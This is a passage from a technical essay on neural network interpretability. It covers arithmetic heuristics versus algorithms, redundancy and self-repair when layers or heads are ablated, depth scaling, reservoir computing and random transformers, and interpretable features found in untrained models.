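This matters for safety training. Developers could find and weaken unwanted behaviours one by one if each were a separate entry in a table. But if behaviour comes from combinations of circuits, some that are harmless on their own could still produce something harmful together, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

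### Telling rules from a general algorithm

A model's mistakes could help show whether it uses separate rules or a clock. In the example with 158, losing a rule leaves the correct answer tied with wrong answers that fit the other rules. These are off by 4, 5, 8, 20 or a multiple of 100, but never by 1. In a noisy clock, a small error in an angle leads to a neighbouring number. If a model uses separate rules, its wrong answers should therefore fit the remaining rules and cluster on sums where a particular rule is weak or missing.

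Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so missing rules don't explain the failures. Those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer, but any mechanism could fail in that way.

In longer sums, where the model produces the digits separately, many mistakes look more like those of a noisy procedure. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that carry errors occur when the model's internal state is close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits. Other errors were scattered more widely, which points to a separate cause. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied a type of carry that arises in about a fifth of columns. For some models, the mistakes fit a formula in which each of these carries has the same chance $p$ of going wrong, whatever happened before. The chance of getting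 all $n$ of them right is then $(1-p)^n$. With $p=1\%$, a 75-digit sum with 15 such carries would be right 86% of the time. One procedure with occasional slips would produce this pattern, which gives no sign of separate rules for particular numbers.

Tests on numbers outside the range the rules cover are less decisive. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with numbers below 100, but only 23% with numbers up to 300. The prompts for the larger range were also barer, which probably explains part of the drop. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents numbers differently from 100 upwards, so a clock could also stop working there. Testing sums left out of training within the familiar range would be more informative. If training left out every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a table of last digits would fail on those sums, while a clock should still get most of them right.

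Nikankin and colleagues showed, by removing neurons, that a rule can matter for the sums it matches, but a neuron that reads a wave and responds only to sums ending in 3 would pass the same test. Changing the wave would be a better test. If researchers turned the last-digit circle by 36°, a model that relies on it should give the next last digit for every sum. If the model used independent rules instead, there would be no single setting that shifts them all.

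Training may determine which method a model learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The model got 1% right when the digits were next to each other and 89% when they had spaces between them. The spaces gave it somewhere to keep the carry. Its remaining wrong answers nearly always had a digit that was off by one. The paper suggests that pretrained models may rely on a bag of heuristics because they never trained on a format with a place for the carry.

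## Why can a language model lose a head or a layer and still answer?

Removing an arithmetic rule from Llama3-8B does less damage than it might, probably because several rules support each answer. Language models also withstand much larger changes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers skipped whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones. Models tolerated this on most tasks, except in the first and last layers. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Maths was the exception in all of these layer experiments.

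Accuracy on maths may fall more because maths needs layers to work in sequence, but the length of the answers could also explain the larger drop. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a written solution to a maths problem can be 100 tokens long. If the damage makes 1% of tokens wrong, about 37% of 100-token solutions will have no mistakes.

The main explanations for why a language model can lose a head or a layer and still answer are averaging and self-repair. In averaging, many components contribute to the answer, and the remaining ones are enough to produce it without changing what they do. In self-repair, later components change their output, which offsets part of the loss. We would expect averaging in a voting ensemble, but self-repair could happen in any network, including a sparse circuit with a backup component.

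### Residual networks as collections of paths

The averaging explanation has its roots in work on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. With two layers, the output for an input $x$ is

$$x+f_1(x)+f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big)$$

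With two layers, information can pass through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. A network with $n$ layers has $2^n$ paths. Deleting one layer blocks half of them and leaves the rest open. In older designs, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so there is only one path and deleting any layer breaks it.

The experiments were consistent with this explanation. Deleting any one layer from an older kind of network with 15 layers reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one of the 54 blocks in a residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. As Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, or shuffled their order, the error rose smoothly. It was about 6% for the intact network, around 20% with ten blocks deleted, and much higher with 20 deleted.

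Nearly all of the training signal also came from short paths, those through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained on only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time had an error of 5.96%, about the same as the 6.10% from ordinary training.

However, we can't count each path as a separate voter. All $2^{54}$ paths are built from the same 54 blocks, so their errors can't be independent. Deleting ten blocks leaves only about one path in a thousand, yet the network still gets about 80% of the images right. We would also expect a smooth decline if the blocks worked in sequence instead of voting, with each slightly refining the work of the block before it.

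### Three ways to use depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, tries to separate these possibilities in language models. Its three accounts predict different changes in the residual stream from layer to layer:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds a new level of abstraction on the previous one. Easy tokens should stop changing early, and a deeper model should have the same early layers as a shallow one, with new layers on top.
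- In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path in small steps. A deeper model should take smaller steps, and neighbouring layers should push the stream in similar directions.
- In ensemble averaging, each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the same overall change. The steps should again shrink with depth, but neighbouring steps can point in quite different directions.

The researchers ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, and the middle layers by far less. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all changed the stream by roughly the same amount. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped changing early.

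In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller updates, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, which is hard to reconcile with compositional assembly. Neighbouring updates were also only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, although in OPT several of the last layers, rather than just one, seemed to behave differently from the rest.

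These measurements describe how much each layer changes the stream, not what it does. A layer that detects the repeated "John" and a layer that copies "Mary" could turn the stream by the same angle. The weak correlation also fits slightly poorly with the idea that the layers average out each other's errors. Suppose the cosine of the angle between neighbouring updates were 0.1. If all the layers made the same change and differed only by random error, each layer's error would have to be three times as large as that change. Averaging 24 layers would still leave an error about 60% as large as the change. Some of the difference between layers is therefore probably useful work rather than noise.

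### Why averaging makes loss fall as 1/depth

Liu and colleagues also use the averaging account to predict how fast a model should improve as it gets deeper. Suppose the ideal change to the stream is $t$, and each of $\ell$ layers supplies a $1/\ell$ share of its own attempt, $t+e_i$, where $e_i$ is the layer's error. The total is

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}(t+e_i)=t+\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}e_i$$

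If the errors of the $\ell$ layers are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $\ell\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $\ell$ divides its variance by $\ell^2$, leaving $\sigma^2/\ell$, so the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Loss is flat at its minimum and grows with the square of a small error, so the extra loss is proportional to $1/\ell$. Doubling the number of layers should therefore halve the extra loss.

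To test this, the researchers fitted a formula to 203 results reconstructed from the models behind DeepMind's Chinchilla study, after leaving out the 40 with the highest losses:

$$L=L_0+\frac{A}{m^{a}}+\frac{B}{\ell^{b}}+\frac{C}{D^{c}}$$

Here $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $L_0$ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The researchers fitted the remaining constants and got 1.2 ± 0.3 for $b$, the exponent for depth. Since the first and last layers seem to do something different, they also tried counting only the layers between them, which gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The fitted losses were off by 0.4% on average.

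The fit supports the prediction, but there are two reasons for caution. Deeper Chinchilla models were also wider, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. And an exponent of 1 doesn't show that the layers' errors are independent. If any two layers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{\ell}\right)$$

The first part doesn't depend on depth, so it would become part of the fitted $L_0$. Layers that shared most of their mistakes could still produce an exponent of 1.

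### When a smooth path gives the same exponent

If the layers followed a smooth path, the exponent would usually be much larger. Suppose the layers are $\ell$ straight steps along a curve. Each step has length $1/\ell$ and misses the curve by an amount proportional to $1/\ell^2$. If the misses are independent, they add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell^2=1/\ell^{3/2}$. Squaring this gives a loss proportional to $1/\ell^3$.

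That calculation assumes that every layer has learned the best possible step. In a model that isn't fully trained, each layer's step points in a slightly wrong direction, and adding layers doesn't improve the directions. Each step contributes an error proportional to $1/\ell$. Independent errors of this size add up to $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell=1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so the squared error scales as $1/\ell$, the same as for averaging.

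Liu and colleagues checked this with small residual networks that had no attention. They trained student networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a teacher network with 128. The teacher's path was smooth when all its layers had identical weights, but jagged when each layer had its own random weights, and no student could follow the jagged path in a few steps.

Students of the jagged teacher had an exponent close to 1 in every setting. With the smooth teacher, the exponent was about 3 when the teacher spread its probability over many answers, but about 1 when it put nearly all its probability on one answer. Concentrating the probability this way slows training, and those students were still improving when the experiment ended. The exponent also rose with further training, from near 1 to 3 in the setting where training finished.

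Liu and colleagues conclude that language models mostly average, because a well-trained smooth path would give an exponent of 3. This is plausible but uncertain. Sharp answers kept the students' exponent at 1, and they may do the same in language models, since text often has one very likely next word. The other evidence against a smooth path is the weak correlation between neighbouring updates, but students of the smooth teacher also made updates that were far from parallel. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent.

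They also accept a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should complete with "Seattle". They added noise to the words "The Space Needle", which made the model fail, and then restored the stream at one layer and one word position at a time. Restoring it at the landmark's name helped in an earlier group of layers, and at "downtown" in a later group. The first group seems to retrieve facts about the landmark, and the second to pick out the city.

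The two groups are good evidence for a sequence of at least two steps, but weaker evidence for averaging within each group. A restored stream contains everything that the earlier layers wrote, so if one layer wrote the fact and another read it ten layers later, restoring any layer in between could recover the answer. The amount of recovery fluctuates within each group, which the paper interprets as a sign of noisy, redundant storage. The result comes from one sentence and only one model, because the five smaller Pythia models tested hardly ever predicted "Seattle" in the first place.

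### Direct and total effects

Averaging and self-repair differ in how the other components behave after a removal. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the answer's score when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components can change their outputs in response. In a transformer, if the final scale also stays fixed, the direct effect is the loss of the component's own term in the output sum.

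Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4.0 points, and one head contributes 2.0 of them. The table shows the effect of removing this head in five invented networks.

| What happens elsewhere | Mary's lead after removal | Direct effect | Total effect | Total minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| A backup head goes from 0 to 1.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| A suppressing head goes from −1.4 to 0 | 3.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
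| The final rescaling amplifies what is left by 10% | 2.2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| A later head that needs this one goes from 2.0 to 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |

The first four networks still answer "Mary", so a researcher who looked only at answers couldn't tell them apart. Comparing the two effects separates passive redundancy, where they are equal, from compensation, where the total effect is smaller, and from a chain, where it is larger. To tell a backup head from a suppressing one, the researcher also has to measure each later component's own contribution before and after the removal.

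### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation more systematically in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Each of their 1,209 prompts required a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole layer of attention heads with that layer's output on other prompts.

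In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The neurons in several late layers also lowered the score of the model's top prediction less than usual.

In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that directly added 2.0 points would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6 points. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of the response came from neurons rather than attention heads. In early layers, the direct effect and the response were only weakly related, because those layers affect the answer mainly through later ones.

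Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can work without them.

### How much compensation happens on ordinary text?

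Removing a whole layer of heads is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead removed single heads while models ran on ordinary text, usually a million tokens. For each head, they looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect.

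The repair was incomplete and uneven. For a single head, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the original loss on others, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the score. An average such as 70% therefore doesn't apply to every component or every input.

Part of the repair doesn't involve any other head or neuron. It comes from the final rescaling, which divides the model's last vector by a scale $S$ that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the scale falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last attention layer with nothing after it, the total effect on a word's score is

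$$\Delta=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

Even a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 points to a 10-point lead. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the head's most important tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Freezing the scale at its original value avoids this distortion.

In many layers, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. The average could also mean that rescaling restores the whole effect in about 30% of cases and little in the others.

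### Backup heads and suppressing neurons

Other repair comes from components that stop lowering the answer's score. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a word's score and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response. The head's direct effect is $x$, but removing it also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer offset at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined.

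The neurons that make the repair vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects largely cancelled out. Each repair could involve a small set of neurons, even though many different neurons can contribute to repairs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that "repair" is misleading in such cases, because the later neuron already cancels part of the head's output in the intact model, and removing the head merely ends that cancellation. The paper tested this in the name circuit of GPT-2 small and in four instruction-tuned models from different families. It also treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of the same intervention. If a neuron always cancels 70% of what a head writes, lowering the head's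 output from 2.0 to zero reduces the cancellation by 1.4, while lowering it to 1.0 reduces the cancellation by 0.7. The apparent amount of repair would change with the method even though the neuron still cancelled the same share.

When a head's direct and total effects differ, the cause of the gap determines which one better measures the head's importance. If a head adds 2.0 points to the answer and a later neuron always cancels 1.4 of them, the head contributes only 0.6 overall, so the total effect is the better measure. The direct effect is better when a true backup head takes over after the first is removed, because the total effect then leaves out a contribution that the model relies on in normal operation.

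Both mechanisms can operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As their combined contribution fell, backup heads contributed more and copy-suppressing heads weakened. By the tenth removal, nearly all the suppression was gone. The paper reports similar breakdowns for OPT and Llama models, but it removed different amounts from different models, so the results don't show which model compensates most.

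In a further test, the researchers deleted the retrieval heads' output only from the input to certain later heads, instead of removing it from the whole network. The suppressing heads became less active, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads did not compensate, so their response to a full removal must depend on other changes in the network as well as the missing input.

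To measure how much one backup head matters, Gong and colleagues removed a group of heads twice, once with the backup head free to respond and once with it frozen at its normal output. The difference between the margins in the two runs is that head's share of the repair. They compared this with their own score, which takes less computation and estimates how much more important each head becomes after the removal. The two measures agreed to some extent in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four types of head.

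### Why would a network have backups?

A backup head may be an ordinary head that usually does little because other heads have already done the same job. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names in some ordinary text. These heads also began copying names in the original task when the researchers gave them the same residual stream input as the main name movers.

This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. An early head might copy a needed name and leave a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is missing, the signal is missing too, and a later head does the copying. Some heads do respond to their own output in this way. When Rushing and Nanda added one GPT-2 medium head's output to the stream before the head ran, the head contributed less.

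Some evidence also suggests that the hypothesis doesn't apply to the whole network. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous word don't seem to have replacements. The S-inhibition heads in the name circuit are hard to explain as drafts of an answer because they steer other heads.

The depth results suggest another limit on how well later layers correct errors. If every layer removed a tenth of the remaining error, 24 layers would leave 8% of the original error and 48 layers would leave 0.6%. Loss would fall exponentially with depth, far faster than $1/\ell$. Later layers may fix some kinds of mistake well, but they probably don't correct errors in general this thoroughly.

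### Do problems with more steps use more layers?

If a model composes results in sequence, a problem with more steps should need more layers, because a layer can only use results from earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They first skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and measured how much each later layer's output changed.

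Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but damaged the next-token prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. Late layers therefore affect the prediction without depending much on one another, which is consistent with a voting ensemble. Late layers also had almost no influence on later tokens, so they don't seem to produce intermediate results that the model reuses.

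This is compatible with the hydra effect, which is strong in the second half of a network, because the two experiments measure different things. A layer's response could restore much of the score for "baseball" while barely changing the layer's overall output, since that score depends on only one direction in a vector with thousands of entries.

The researchers then compared easy problems with hard ones. They found no shift towards later layers for questions that required more facts in sequence, or for maths problems rated as harder. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

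The model could still contain circuits of a few steps. A three-step procedure such as the one for the name task could run in the same layers every time. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output from the input of individual later layers, they found a few pairs of layers with a strong dependence, some of which looked like induction circuits. In most pairs, the earlier layer had little direct effect on the later one, so a few chains may coexist with many nearly independent updates.

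A more tightly controlled test by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found a modest effect of difficulty. They gave models short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and asked how two of the people were related. The stories had two to ten links, and the answer was always one token, so the model had to find it in one pass. They applied the model's final readout to the stream after each layer to see when the right answer appeared.

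In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In the largest, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that previous work missed this difference because it used looser definitions of difficulty and averaged over many tokens. Their evidence is still limited, partly because the models were often wrong about long stories. They also found that the last position gathers information earlier in longer stories, but this supporting result disappeared when the stories contained a wider range of relationships.

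Transformers can learn to compose steps in sequence if their training requires it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions in which each answer is needed to look up the next. A model that had learned to answer four-step questions found the intermediate answers layer by layer. The paper also proves that this method needs more layers as the number of steps grows, and reports that learning it takes a great deal of training data. General text may contain too few problems of this kind to make sequential lookup worth learning, especially as a model can write out its intermediate steps and read them back.

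Using more depth doesn't guarantee a better method, however. Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on stories with up to ten links. When all the weights could change, the models used more layers for harder stories, which is the clearest sign of step-by-step processing in the results, but they did worse on stories with 11 to 15 links. When only the attention weights could change, the models reached their answers at about the same depth for every length and stayed accurate on the longer stories.

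## How much can a network do with random, untrained internal features?

Reservoir computing leaves every internal weight at its random starting value and trains only the output. This restricts training much more than the experiments that changed only a model's attention weights did.

### Echoes in a random pool

Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, describes a pool of units that reads a signal one step at a time. In the simplest version, the activities of the units at step $n+1$ are

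$$x(n+1)=\tanh\big(W_{\text{in}}\,u(n+1)+W\,x(n)\big)$$

where $u$ is the input, the random weights $W_{\text{in}}$ carry it into the pool, and the random weights $W$ connect the units to one another. The function tanh squeezes each activity into the range from −1 to 1. Since $x(n)$ appears on the right, the pool's state also depends on earlier inputs. The output is a weighted sum of the activities, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and training changes only the weights $w_i$. Finding the best ones is an ordinary linear regression, which takes a single calculation.

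In Jaeger's first example, the pool had 100 units with about 5% of the possible connections between them. The input was a sine wave, and the readout had to produce half of its seventh power. None of the units had been designed to compute a seventh power. Jaeger ran the pool for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 and fitted the readout to the rest. The typical test error was below one ten-millionth, although a repeating wave is an easy test.

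The method works only if the influence of old inputs dies away, a property called fading memory. If a single unit keeps half of its activity at each step, an input from ten steps ago contributes about a thousandth of its original size. If the unit multiplied its activity by 1.1 instead, old inputs would outweigh new ones. Jaeger proves that the effect of a pool's starting state fades if $W$ shrinks the difference between any two states. In practice a weaker condition was enough, and he scaled the random weights to meet it, so the pool is not entirely untuned.

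Wolfgang Maass, Natschläger and Markram independently arrived at a similar method in work on the brain. Their paper, *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, compares a circuit of neurons to a liquid whose ripples carry traces of every pebble dropped into it. Their "liquid state machine" needs a circuit that responds differently to different inputs and a readout flexible enough to turn those responses into the right outputs. They prove that such machines can approximate any computation that works the same way at all times and whose memory of past inputs fades, though the theorem doesn't limit how large the circuit must be. Several readouts can also use the same circuit at once, each for a different task.

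*Harnessing nonlinearity* (Jaeger and Haas, 2004) reports that a reservoir predicted a standard chaotic signal 2,400 times more accurately than earlier techniques.

### Exclusive-or with one random feature

Exclusive-or (XOR) shows why random features help. Its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs can produce this, because a weighted sum's outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as its outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). For XOR, the totals must be 0 and 2.

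Now add one feature with arbitrary weights, $h=\text{ReLU}(0.7x_1+0.4x_2-0.5)$, and let the readout use it together with the raw inputs. The readout $2x_1+x_2-5h$ is then exactly right:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Random feature $h$ | Readout $2x_1+x_2-5h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Many other values would work as well as 0.7, 0.4 and −0.5, because the feature only has to be on for some of the four inputs and off for others. If its three numbers come from a standard normal distribution, it meets this condition a little under half the time, so a pool of ten features almost certainly contains a usable one.

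The number of random features needed can grow rapidly with the number of inputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and a readout that must match an arbitrary rule on all of them may need hundreds of random features. With 30 inputs, it may need hundreds of millions. Training the features can avoid the need for so many if the rule has structure to exploit.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

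Three different claims all go under the idea that a network works like a reservoir:

- A network with random internal features can do the task.
- A trained network's features stay close to their random starting point.
- A trained network has generic features, which may have changed a great deal in training, and readouts select from them.

The XOR example supports only the claim about what random networks can do. That claim matters because it shows how little training a task may require, but a trained network could still do the same task in a completely different way. The reservoir-like hypothesis requires only that a network's features are generic, and a trained network could have generic features that look nothing like the random ones it started with.

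### What random transformers can do

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* tested how much a transformer can do with random inner layers. Most of its models had two layers and a stream 1,024 numbers wide. The roughly 25 million weights in the attention heads and neurons stayed at their random values. Training changed only the input table, the position vectors and the output table, which together had about 204,000 numbers for modular addition.

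The four main tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that follows a given marker in a list, adding two ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. The table gives accuracy on new examples. "Input" includes the position vectors.

| Task | All weights trained | Input and output trained | Only output trained | Only input trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
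| Finding a value | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |

The "only output trained" column shows the true reservoir set-up, which does badly on three of the four tasks. In modular addition, the readout learned 48% of the training sums but did no better than guessing on new ones. Training only the input was enough for three tasks. These models therefore work mainly because of the trained input, whereas a reservoir depends on its readout.

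The failure doesn't rule out better reservoirs. With standard random weights, the attention heads probably attend almost equally to every word, so the inner layers can do little more than average the text. A version that replaced attention with a plain sum over earlier words scored about the same as the model with random attention, reaching 17.7% on finding a value and 26.4% on ten-digit addition. Jaeger chose the scale of his random weights carefully, whereas this model used the standard scale. Larger random weights might have given the readout more varied features.

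The paper attributes these successes to "subspace selection", in which the trained input table places words in a few directions along which the random layers already compute something useful. In modular addition, the ten most important directions held 64% of the variation after the first layer, compared with 21.5% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable coordinates held only about 3%, so the computation used a few directions that were spread across many coordinates.

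Width matters because useful directions are rare in a random network. With a width of only 16, the random transformer got 1.3% of modular sums right, while the fully trained one got 97.2%. When random transformers were trained to imitate small target networks, one with a width of 512 did well until the target's width passed about 12, and then its errors rose sharply.

Random layers were also poor at storing facts. When trained to memorize arbitrary associations, a small transformer with random inner layers learned 4.5% of them, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%. Part of that gap arises because freezing the inner layers leaves fewer parameters to train, but the random model also stored only 0.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.9 for the fully trained model.

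On simple children's stories, the best random transformer had a loss of 2.64, which means it typically gave the right next token a probability of 7%. A fully trained transformer had a loss of 1.35, or 26%. The random model wrote mostly grammatical sentences that stayed roughly on topic, but it needed about 10 million trained parameters to match a fully trained model with 0.7 million. Using four random layers instead of two made it slightly worse.

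The paper also reviews work in which researchers found accurate subnetworks inside random networks just by choosing which connections to keep. This gives some support to the concern that circuit searches in GPT-2 may assemble circuits that the model doesn't use.

### Reservoirs and transformers on Shakespeare

*Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* compared reservoirs and transformers on 9 million characters of Shakespeare. Each model read 32 characters and predicted the next. The ordinary reservoir's only trained part was a linear readout. An attention-enhanced reservoir also had a small trained network that changed the readout's weights according to the reservoir's state.

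The models had between about 15,000 and 155,000 trained numbers. The best test losses were:

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability of the right character |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.67 | 19% |
| Attention-enhanced reservoir | 1.73 | 18% |
| Ordinary reservoir | 2.01 | 13% |

Guessing would give 1.7%, so even the ordinary reservoir learned a lot. But comparing models by their trained weights alone favours the reservoirs. The largest one had 2,600 units and up to 6.8 million random connections besides its 153,000 trained weights. The transformers also represented each character with only 16 numbers, and a wider, shallower design might have done better.

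The attention-enhanced reservoir performed much better than the ordinary one, even though its pool was far smaller, with at most 160 units. Its improvement therefore comes from training a more powerful readout. This only weakly supports the idea that random features account for most of the performance, because the readout is itself a small trained network.

The paper also measured how many of the seven- and eight-character sequences in each model's writing occur in real Shakespeare. The transformer and the attention-enhanced reservoir did about equally well, and the ordinary reservoir did worse. This measure of quality is limited because a model could score highly by repeating one common phrase. The timings that favour reservoirs exclude the time needed to run the reservoir itself, on the assumption that special hardware such as an optical circuit would run it almost instantly.

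### Do trained features stay near their random start?

In theory, a network can learn a task while its features hardly change. This is called lazy training. Suppose a network has $N$ neurons, neuron $i$ contributes $c_i$, and the output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i$$

To raise the output by 1, the contributions must rise by $\sqrt N$ in total, or $1/\sqrt N$ each. With 10,000 neurons, that is only 0.01 per neuron. The whole network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights $w$:

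$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

For a given input $x$, the slopes $\nabla f(x;w_0)$ depend only on the random starting weights $w_0$. Training therefore amounts to fitting a linear readout to fixed random features. These features are the slopes for every weight in the network, rather than the activities of its last layer.

If the output is the plain average of the contributions, with $1/N$ in place of $1/\sqrt N$, each contribution must rise by 1. The neurons then have to change substantially, which is called feature learning. Real networks can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on their width, the size of their starting weights and how they are trained.

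The clock-arithmetic networks clearly learn features. Random phases are enough for their vote, but training turns most of their neurons from mixtures of frequencies into single-frequency waves.

The models trained on children's stories provide some evidence against lazy training in language models. After the first layer of the fully trained model, the ten most variable of its 512 coordinates held 16.4% of the variation, compared with 2.9% in a model with random layers and 2% if all coordinates varied equally. The large gap in loss between the two models also shows that training the inner layers helped, but it doesn't strictly rule out lazy training, which can use the slopes for all the weights as features, a richer set than the random model's readout could use. Features that appear only after training are stronger evidence.

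### Sparse autoencoders find tidy features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they replaced the input vectors of a trained model with fresh noise at every word, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

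To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of when the feature is active, then used the description to tell passages with the active words marked from passages with the wrong words marked. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the trained version scored noticeably higher than the random one.

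Random layers can produce interpretable features because they preserve much of the structure of the text. If an input vector is a mixture of a few word features, $x=Dz$, a random matrix turns it into $Wx=(WD)z$. This changes the features' directions, but the same few are still active. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" even though the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers can make activity look sparser than the input, but they don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

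The features of the trained and random models were less alike than their scores suggest. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random models responded to only one or a few words at every depth. This is evidence that training builds features beyond those the random start provides, though responding to more words isn't the same as being abstract.

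*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a much sharper contrast between random and trained models when looking for readable features directly in a model's internal coordinates, without training an autoencoder. The average score was 0.61 for a random Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.80 for the trained one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gaps were similar for Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search found no coherent feature in any of the random models. The two results are compatible because an autoencoder can learn to pick out word features that no small set of coordinates shows clearly.

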